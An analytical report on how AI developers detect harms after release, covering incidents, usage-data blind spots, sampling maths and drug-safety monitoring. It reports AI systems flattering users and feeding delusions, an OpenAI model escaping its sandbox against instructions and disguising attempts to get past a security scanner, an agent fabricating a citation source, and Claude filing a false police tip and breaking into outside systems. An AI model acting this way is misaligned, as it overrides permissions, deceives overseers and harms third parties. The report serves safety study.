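These reports can be read as largely supporting expert threat models. Experts had already identified biological weapons as a threat, and the people who wrote the usage policies had thought of surveillance, weapons design and cyberattacks. None of the cyber operations in the September report depended on an entirely new technique. On this reading, the cases mainly correct details, such as who the attackers are and how much work they leave to an agent.

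Only one of the seven harm areas, biological misuse, is a tracked risk in Anthropic's framework. OpenAI tracks two of the seven, and Google DeepMind tracks three if its category of harmful manipulation includes influence operations. A critic could argue that the developers failed to imagine the other harms. The developers would reply that they left those harms out on purpose, because they reserve frameworks for the most severe ones. That is a fair reply, but it is harder to say whether they judged the severity correctly. The Mali system could affect most of a country's population, though the reports do not show how many people it harmed.

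How developers select cases complicates both arguments. Anthropic chose cases partly for their novelty, which makes its experts look more surprised than they would in a random sample. If even these cases contain no clear example of a harm that nobody had described, that seems to count in the experts' favour. But investigators mostly look for violations of existing rules, so they would have had no reason to ban a user or write up a case if the harm was so unexpected that no policy prohibited it.

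The reports suggest that experts imagined most of the harms but prepared unevenly for them. They also show that wrong assumptions about details, such as the attacker's skills and resources, can matter a great deal. Anthropic's bioweapons trial is useful for assessing the risk from an untrained person trying to write a plan, but it provides almost no evidence about a virologist who already has a laboratory and wants to finish a month's work in a week.

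## Incidents in live use that earlier tests had missed

Models can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described several failures of this kind that their tests had not caught. One update made ChatGPT flatter its users, an experimental OpenAI model worked around its restrictions, and Claude models acted on real websites in ways Anthropic had not intended.

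### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything users proposed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

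Users quickly noticed the problem, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model flattered users and supported delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night, about three days after the rollout began, and started to restore the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

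Before the launch, some of the OpenAI staff who tried the updated model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the update. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the staff's concerns and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial results were weaker evidence than they seemed because OpenAI judges trials using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training rewards. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and that model will then score well in a trial that counts the same ratings. A larger trial would have had the same bias and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes that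 had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A direct test for sycophancy should have caught the problem, but OpenAI had none among its release checks. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who later analysed the Brooks transcripts, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec said models should not be sycophantic. This is therefore a second-grade harm that the developer had foreseen.

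OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Until then, it had mostly reserved such blocks for harms caused by malicious users. The rollback removed only the worst of the sycophancy, since ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions the following month.

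### A model that kept trying

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes what else the model did when a limited group of staff used it.

In one task, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. It was told to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on call for results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's rules. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its work publicly.

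OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak was harmless and even useful to others, but confidential data would have been just as hard to take back.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner.

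OpenAI's earlier tests were for models that worked for shorter periods, and this matters a great deal if a model keeps trying. Suppose each attempt to get around a restriction has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(success) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each independent attempt to get out of a sandbox has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over 10 attempts and 87% over 200. The sandbox would usually hold in a short test but probably fail during a long project. Many safeguards also checked one action at a time, so they could approve every step of a plan that nobody would have approved as a whole.

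OpenAI doesn't say when staff first noticed the failures or when it paused access, so we can't tell how long staff took to discover them. By 20 July, staff had been using the model again for several weeks.

### Turning failures into tests

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks and gave users more ways to inspect what it was doing. It added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the work and ask the user to check it. OpenAI reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures.

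Staff tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it ran, so the mild outcome was partly luck.

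Tests derived from incidents have an advantage over invented ones because the failure has already happened in realistic conditions. But OpenAI designed its safeguards around these same failures, so the tests share the weakness Mowshowitz saw in Anthropic's list of pathways to catastrophe. A better check would be to hide some incidents from the people who train the model and design the monitor, then see whether the safeguards catch them. OpenAI does not report doing this.

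Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but argued that it had mostly treated the symptoms. He doubted that the model had simply forgotten its instructions. He thought it put finishing the task above what the user had allowed, a tendency that better monitoring does not remove. He also thought that none of the failures were unexpected, since AI safety researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour for years. OpenAI called the failures "novel", but it showed only that its tests did not cover them, so they do not count as first-grade surprises.

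### The false murder tip

Anthropic's models did similar things outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

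Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude filled in the site's form as if it might have information about a real killing.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The department learned of it only when Anthropic contacted it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, including the time Anthropic needed to find, check and report the case. If the tip had passed the spam filter, detectives could have spent some of that time following a false lead.

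A simple Petri audit with an invented website could have shown whether Claude would stop before sending a sensitive form, but somebody would first have had to think of a police tip line. Like a bottom-up method, choosing pages at random was a good way to reach situations nobody had planned for. The mistake was to let the model act on live sites, when staff could have used saved copies of the same random pages.

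According to Fortune, Anthropic's report attributed most of the behaviour to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. The company is changing its training to reduce this. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents*, adds that Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents.

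### Searching through old records

Sizov reports that Anthropic found these cases afterwards, in a review of its models' activity that began in July. That month the company also discovered that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation.

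Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company searched for these break-ins. Staff began with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. They used an AI agent to search the transcripts so that they could disclose any incidents quickly. The search found the three break-ins but missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August, while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator. The missing group contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had committed in January.

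Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It used two stages:

1. A broad scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses.
2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged, or about 2% of the total.

A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 85 working years to read them all. The two stages make the search affordable, but a case has to pass both:

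share of cases found = share flagged by the scan × share of those that Claude recognises

If both stages catch 90% of the cases that reach them, the whole search catches 81%, but the real shares are unknown. The search found all four known break-ins again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a search that catches only 47% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so a different kind of break-in might have been harder to recognise.

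Searching old records also requires knowing what to look for. Anthropic could look for internet access because it already knew that this had gone wrong. The search could find earlier cases and show how far back the problem went, but it was much less likely to reveal an unrelated harm that nobody had thought to describe.

### Who notices first

These incidents came to light in different ways, and each way of finding them has its own blind spots.

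| Route | Example | Speed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | The flattering GPT-4o update | Days | Harms that users enjoy or do not notice |
| Use by staff | OpenAI's long-running model | Depends on how closely staff watch | Situations that arise only in customers' work |
| Automated monitoring | Anthropic's detector for escape attempts | Immediate when it works | Behaviour it was not built to recognise |
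| Record searches | The January break-in | Weeks to months | Anything outside the records or the search criteria |
| Outside testers | Mythos 5 in British government tests | Depends on when they get access | Products and data they cannot examine |

User complaints worked well for GPT-4o because users could see the flattery. They work less well for agents, whose actions may affect people who aren't using the model. Of the three organisations whose break-ins Anthropic found in July, two had replied by the time CPO Magazine reported on the incidents, and neither had known about the intrusion. The Philadelphia police had not noticed the false tip either. Victims who do notice something odd may have no reason to suspect an AI model.

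Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one case, so the behaviour was easy to find in this setting. The figure does not show how often it would happen with the safeguards on.

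Automated monitoring is the only one of these routes that can stop an action before it does damage. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier could have prevented the break-ins, but probably not the false tip, because Claude was supposed to be on the web and only filled in a form.

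Staff can notice problems that no classifier covers, but they need somewhere to report them. OpenAI introduced a new internal reporting process in September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six incidents it disclosed all came to light in training or evaluation. In one, an agent worked out an answer with code, then put a file online without the user's permission to have a web page to cite (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags new incidents of 'concerning' behavior*). Someone checking only whether the citation existed would have missed that the agent had created the source itself.

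### Discovery or exposure

OpenAI cites its experience with the long-running model as a reason for staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few people, watches what happens, and gradually expands access. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never fully match real use. A small first stage lets staff find problems while they can still pause the model. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon and saw it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular tool even though doing so slowed its own work.

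One reason to release an update in small stages is that harms can show up while few people are affected. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week. A first stage with 30,000 users would have a 95% chance of producing at least one case in a week, and would harm three people on average. If a developer released the same update to 500 million people at once, it would harm 50,000 in the first week.

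The objection is that those three people are still harmed, and may never have agreed to take the risk. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. The Philadelphia police had not agreed to be part of an experiment either. Mowshowitz accepts that gradual improvements provide early warnings, and counts this as the main advantage of the approach. But he objects to developers fixing each visible failure and carrying on, because the underlying tendency may survive until a model is capable enough to do serious damage. He also warns that more training could teach a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

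Both sides have a point, but staged release finds problems only if someone can recognise them and is willing to act. OpenAI tried GPT-4o in a small user trial, then went ahead with the release because the trial measured the wrong thing. The company's promised "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models early and give direct feedback, is better on both counts because the volunteers would know they were testing and could describe problems that a thumbs-up cannot express.

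Agents make it harder to keep the first stage small. OpenAI limited who could use its long-running model, but the model still posted its work where anyone could copy it. The number of websites and systems an agent can reach may matter more than the number of people using it.

Cutting off internet access during tests solves that problem. Anthropic has done so for its internal evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders, but it can also hide misbehaviour. Claude's misbehaviour on real websites appeared only because it could reach them. Simulated websites can replace live ones to some extent, but a small difference in the environment can hide a lot, as OpenAI's poor forecast for calculator hacking showed. If the simulations are not realistic enough, customers will be the first to see how a new agent behaves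 on the open web.

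## What a developer's own records leave out

Once a model reaches customers, its developer can study it only through the conversations it keeps and is free to analyse. These are not a random sample of what people do with AI. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases someone observes differ systematically from the cases they don't, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. If a developer analyses a share w of its traffic, the true rate of a harm is:

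overall rate = w × rate in the analysed traffic + (1 − w) × rate in the rest

Suppose the analysed traffic is 60% of the total and contains 10 cases per 100,000 conversations, while the rest contains 40 per 100,000. The overall rate is 22 per 100,000, but a study of only the analysed traffic will produce an estimate of about 10, however large the sample.

### Customers outside the sample

These studies exclude many customers because of contracts or privacy settings. Tamkin and colleagues left all business customers out of Clio's published results, including everyone who uses Claude through the API, the interface developers use to build their own products. Clio's safety runs cover some of this traffic but skip certain organisations whose agreements stop Anthropic from retaining their data. Williams and colleagues also left business and API traffic out of OpenAI's replay study, along with Temporary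 Chats, attachments and users who had opted out.

If a company builds a companion app or a medical assistant on the API, its users' problems will therefore be missing from both sets of results. Temporary Chats probably include some unusually sensitive conversations, since people choose that setting when they don't want a record.

Attachments are also common. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Of those who used them in their free time, 28% had uploaded images. Some of these uploads could be risky. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes cases in which ChatGPT offered a diagnosis from symptoms, a picture or a lab report without adequate safeguards. A replay without attachments would miss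 many such cases.

People who opt out are probably unusual too, in that they know or worry more about privacy than most users. Only 14% of Grosse and Ebert's respondents knew that they could stop a company from training on their data, and 77% were not sure.

### Open-weight models and rivals

A developer has no records of what people do with other companies' models. The best public evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens. Role-play made up about 52% of that third, and programming another 15% to 20%. The researchers think open models attract role-play partly because they often have weaker content filters.

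By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional use found that companionship and romantic role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations on Claude.ai. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenRouter's measures tokens rather than conversations and its category also includes games and adult content. Even so, the gap is large enough that Claude's records are a poor place to look for harms from role-play.

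Users also move between models. Closed models' share of role-play tokens on OpenRouter fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year. When users take a harmful kind of role-play from a closed model to an open one, the closed model's developer records less of it, although nobody is safer.

Open models have since grown further on OpenRouter. In June 2026, the investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. He cautioned that they were still a fraction of all AI use. OpenRouter is popular with developers who switch models easily, so its figures are weak evidence about the average ChatGPT user.

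OpenRouter's data also has gaps. Aubakirova and colleagues saw only details such as the model and the number of tokens, not the conversations. The categories come from a program that reads up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has a record of it.

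### People who hide, split their work or get banned

Malicious users have reasons to hide some of their activity from any one developer. In October 2025, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. ChatGPT's records would contain the prompts but not the finished videos. Records can also mislead investigators about where users are. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the network that campaigned against American data centres probably operated from China, where OpenAI does not allow access, and got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

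Splitting a task across developers can also keep each part below the level that triggers an investigation. Suppose every developer investigates an account after ten suspicious requests. A person who sends 24 to one developer will trigger an investigation, but if they send eight to each of three developers, nobody will investigate.

Bans then leave a higher share of careful users among those who misuse a model. Suppose 1,000 people misuse it, 800 carelessly and 200 carefully, and each month the developer catches half of the careless users and 5% of the careful ones. It bans 410 people in the first month. If nobody new arrives, about 100 careless and 171 careful users remain after three months, and the developer bans only about 59 people in the fourth. Misuse has fallen, but by less than the drop in bans suggests, because the developer now catches 22% of the remaining offenders each month instead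 of 41%. Staff who study the banned accounts to learn what misuse looks like will also learn mostly about careless users.

A banned person may also come back with a new account. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that its automated system had detected a user's account, staff had reviewed it, and the company had shut it down in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the second account only after police named the attacker.

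A refusal can also lead a user to switch to another model. ChatGPT declined to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the campaign probably went ahead with Chinese models running on local computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). If the user had not returned to ChatGPT weeks later to edit a report on the campaign, OpenAI's records would have shown only a successful refusal.

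### Why people asked and what happened next

Even a complete transcript may not reveal why someone made a request. In a survey by Grosse and Ebert, about a quarter of respondents (231 people) said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused to. They gave three motives about equally often: entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. A jailbreak filter might flag all of them along with real attackers. The survey can't measure how many attackers there are, because someone planning a crime is unlikely to admit it to a researcher.

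The risk of an answer also depends on who receives it. A fasting plan that suits a healthy adult could be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, totaling 202,590 conversations. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate 5,657 health conversations twice, once without the user's history and once with a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations.

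About a quarter of the conversations that seemed low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it. The change was largest for fitness and lifestyle advice, where the high-risk share rose from 28–38%, depending on the country, to 55–68%. OpenAI may hold the same histories, but a study that samples single conversations does not use them.

The size of this effect is uncertain, because a judge that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may rate any advice as riskier. The researchers could test this by giving the judge another user's profile. They also measured only risk and do not know whether anyone became ill.

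Chat records have the same limitation, since they usually end before the user acts on the advice. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a review of the risks of chatbots, cites a survey in which 70% of users called ChatGPT helpful and 10% said following its guidance harmed them. People can be wrong about what harmed them, and the figure does not measure how serious the harm was. But the answers that caused harm may have looked ordinary in the logs.

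A chatbot can harm people who never use it. In one of the donated conversations, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. If the baby fell ill, OpenAI's records would not show it unless the parent came back and said so.

### How rare failures escape a sample

Even if a developer had a perfectly random sample of all conversations, the sample could miss a rare failure. If the failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a sample of n includes at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing a case. Williams and colleagues give the harder example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

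One case is often not enough. An analyst may dismiss a single strange conversation as a glitch, and Clio's research version hides any cluster below its aggregation threshold. If the analyst needs at least m cases, the chance of getting them is approximately:

P(at least m) = 1 − e^(−pn) × [1 + pn + (pn)²/2! + … + (pn)^(m−1)/(m−1)!]

This table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of success:

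| Cases needed | Failure rate of 3 in 100,000 | Failure rate of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 30 million |
| 10 | 520,000 | 160 million |
| 25 | 1.1 million | 340 million |
| 100 | 3.9 million | 1.2 billion |

A minimum of 25 cases therefore makes the required sample about 11 times as large. This is still optimistic for Clio, because it assumes that every case lands in the same cluster and that the cases come from enough different people. If the summaries describe the failure in different ways, the cases may be split among several clusters that are each too small to appear.

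This is partly why Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 conversations, not 100,000, to audit for new misbehaviour at the higher of these rates. They also wanted 95% confidence even with as many as ten new behaviours to find.

The analyst also has to recognise the cases. If a detector wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 will produce about 100 false alarms along with the three real cases.

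Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose a filter picks out 1% of conversations, and this 1% contains 90% of the one-in-10-million failures. The failures are then 90 times as common in the filtered set, and a sample of 1 million from it is almost certain to contain at least one.

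But someone has to know what to filter for. If nobody expected this kind of failure, the filtered 1% might contain only 0.1% of the cases. A sample drawn from it would then have a 1% chance of including one, compared with 10% for a random sample of the same size. Targeted sampling is therefore best for measuring rare harms that people have already described. A developer looking for unforeseen harms has to keep part of its sample random, and that part will still miss most very rare failures.

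### Abilities that no released model has

If no released model can do something, such as design a new pathogen, no amount of usage data will show what happens when one can. Developers' frameworks are largely about dangers of this kind, so usage data can't replace testing new models or reasoning about what they might be able to do.

Old records can at least show demand. If many people ask for help with something and the model fails, they may try again with its successor. The records give only partial warning, because people stop asking for things they know a model can't do, and they think of some uses only after the ability exists. Williams and colleagues warn that replaying old conversations has the same weakness, even if the sample is weighted towards risky ones.

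### What companies choose to look for and publish

Outsiders usually see only what a developer decides to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, because rivals could use it to learn about their customers. Fear of embarrassment may have a similar effect. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) point out in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention erotic content. They classified 10% of the English conversations in WildChat, the public collection of chats, as sexually explicit. They argue that the companies have little financial reason to be forthright.

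This is suggestive, but WildChat is an unusual comparison. Its users needed no account, so it may have attracted people who wanted explicit material, and a few were extremely active. Counting only one conversation per user cuts fiction's share of WildChat from 34% to 7.1%, and the share of explicit material may be similarly inflated. The companies may also have filed erotic conversations under a broad heading such as content creation. Anthropic's Clio paper does discuss sexually explicit role-play, though mainly as something for the company's safety staff to stop.

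A company's interests can also affect which questions its staff ask. Measuring a harm creates documents that a court or regulator may later demand, so a cautious company may prefer not to measure it. But a company that ignores a harm may face a worse scandal later. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed possible signs of suicidal planning, although the figure was bound to attract bad publicity. Commercial interests don't suppress everything, but outsiders can't tell which studies a company decided against.

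### Filling the gaps

Developers could pool their records, which would help most against people who split a task across different developers' models, because investigators could connect the parts. Developers already exchange some leads, such as OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the fake campaign in Kenya. Pooling would do less for rare failures. Combining a million conversations from each of three developers would raise the chance of catching a one-in-10-million failure from 10% to 26%, and only if all three models had the same fault. The pool would also be a tempting target for hackers and governments, and it would still contain nothing from models that people run themselves.

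A public collection avoids some of these problems. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government platform where people can try language models for free and without an account, and their conversations go into public datasets. The platform had attracted more than 300,000 unique visitors by February 2026. But people who know that others may read their words are unlikely to discuss a crime, and may hesitate to discuss a mental health crisis.

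Giving outside researchers access to private records would provide more realistic data. Williams and colleagues found that recent ChatGPT conversations gave better forecasts than the public WildChat dataset. Independent researchers could also ask questions that a company would avoid. However, the company usually decides who gets access and on what terms. In Anthropic's three partner studies, the outside researchers could not read the conversations. The records would also still lack data from customers whose contracts or settings exclude them.

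Surveys can reach people whatever product they use. Of Grosse and Ebert's 906 respondents, 840 used ChatGPT, 322 used Microsoft's Copilot and 188 used Google's Gemini, so at least 222 must have used more than one. A survey can also ask about motives and consequences. But people forget, or give the answer that sounds best, and they can only answer questions a researcher thought to ask. Surveys can also miss rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a random sample of 906 users has about a 40% chance of including nobody affected.

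In data donation, users download their own chat histories and give them to researchers, so the developer has no say in what the researchers study. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 people who used their right under European privacy law to obtain their data. Each person also filled in a survey, so the researchers could compare what people said about their use with what they had typed.

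Donors may still hold back whatever embarrasses them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and warns that users chose which ones to share. The researchers kept only 145 after removing very short transcripts and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked for complete histories, which makes such selection harder. But their donors were paid crowdworkers, mostly young and male in India and Pakistan, and anyone with something to hide could decline.

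Their study also shows why independent data is valuable. High-risk health conversations became more common with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, a result that OpenAI would have little reason to publicize. The trend may reflect longer conversations rather than worse advice. The researchers scored each conversation by its worst message, so longer conversations had more chances to count as high-risk, and they suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer.

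Donated datasets are also small. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random group of 1,252 users would include about one such person in a given week, and that person may be among the least likely to sign up for a study.

Of these remedies, only surveys routinely cover what happened after the conversation, and the people who suffered most may be too ill to answer, or dead. Doctors, relatives and police are more likely to know what happened, but may not know that a chatbot was involved. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the chat records but found the second account only once it also had the name known to police.

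## Drug safety monitoring as a model for AI

Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of harms from medicines after they are on the market. It tries to combine what a drug company knows about its sales with what doctors see in patients, because a doctor who treats a bad reaction may never suspect the drug. Several researchers and lawmakers want something similar for AI, where a company holds the chat records and other people see the consequences.

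### Why regulators keep watching after approval

Companies usually test a new medicine on a few thousand people before it goes on sale. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including at least one case, and doctors could easily attribute a single case to chance. Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be about 100 cases.

Researchers also often leave pregnant women, very old people and anyone with several illnesses out of trials, and may stop monitoring participants after a few months. Harms that do appear in a trial may still be missing from the published article. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of articles in six leading medical journals, which found that 27.1% gave no information on severe adverse events and 47.4% gave none on patients who dropped out because of one.

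Thalidomide is the best-known case of a harm that testing missed. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote that almost 20% of the babies he had seen whose mothers took the drug had severe abnormalities, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had independently linked the drug to the abnormalities. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children. Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected drug reactions.

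The harm from rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was much harder to detect. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people with arthritis, so an individual doctor had no reason to blame a painkiller. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected its users, and without a placebo group the trial could not settle the question. Bresalier and colleagues reported the results of a later, placebo-controlled trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005. Serious clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Merck had withdrawn the drug in September 2004.

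Doctors noticed thalidomide's harms because the injuries were so unusual. Vioxx made a common illness more common, which nobody can see without a comparison group. AI harms probably divide the same way. A psychiatrist may report a patient who believes a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy to them, because the case is odd. If chatbots made lonely people slightly lonelier, no individual case would look unusual.

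### Comparing complaints about different models

Once a regulator has enough voluntary reports, its staff look for signals, which are patterns strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove cause. One standard tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which the Yellow Card scheme uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. The PRR compares the share of reports about one drug that concern a particular reaction with the same share for all other drugs.

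The method would work on complaints about AI models too. Suppose a complaints office has received these reports:

| | False claims of finished work | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | a = 30 | b = 1,970 | 2,000 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 9,940 | 10,000 |

The ratio is:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (30/2,000) / (60/10,000) = 1.5% / 0.6% = 2.5

Small counts can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval:

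interval = e^(ln PRR ± 1.96 × √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)])

Here the interval runs from about 1.6 to 3.9. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, the lower end of the interval is above 1, and the chi-squared value, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, is at least 4. The invented model meets all four, with a chi-squared value of about 18.

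A PRR of 2.5 means that false claims make up 2.5 times as large a share of complaints about this model as of complaints about the others, not that this model makes false claims 2.5 times as often. Suppose people used it for 10 million sessions and all the other models together for another 10 million. It would then have 3 complaints about false claims per million sessions, and the others would have 6. Its users would complain about false claims half as often, but false claims would still be a larger share of their complaints because they complain even less about everything else.

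The ratio also changes when the number of unrelated complaints changes. If an update gave the model an irritating personality and 3,000 users complained about it, the share of complaints about false claims would fall to 30 of 5,000. The PRR would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though the model was making as many false claims as before.

The ratio also doesn't identify a cause. Programmers might choose this model for their longest jobs, which offer more opportunities to leave something unfinished. The next step would be to compare models on similar jobs, or to give them the same job and check the results. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* applies these methods to cancer drugs and treats its signals as hypotheses, not as measures of absolute risk or causal effects.

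Before anyone can count complaints about an unforeseen harm, someone has to create a category for it, such as "false claims of finished work". If half of the 60 complaints about other models had gone into a different category, such as "made things up", the PRR would have been 5. Medicine has standard dictionaries for coding symptoms, but AI developers share nothing comparable. A program like Clio could propose categories from the text of the complaints, but people would still have to define them.

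### Missing reports and unwanted publicity

Most drug reactions never reach the regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctors don't always report the worst reactions more reliably than others. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% of 674 episodes in Canada over six years reached the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

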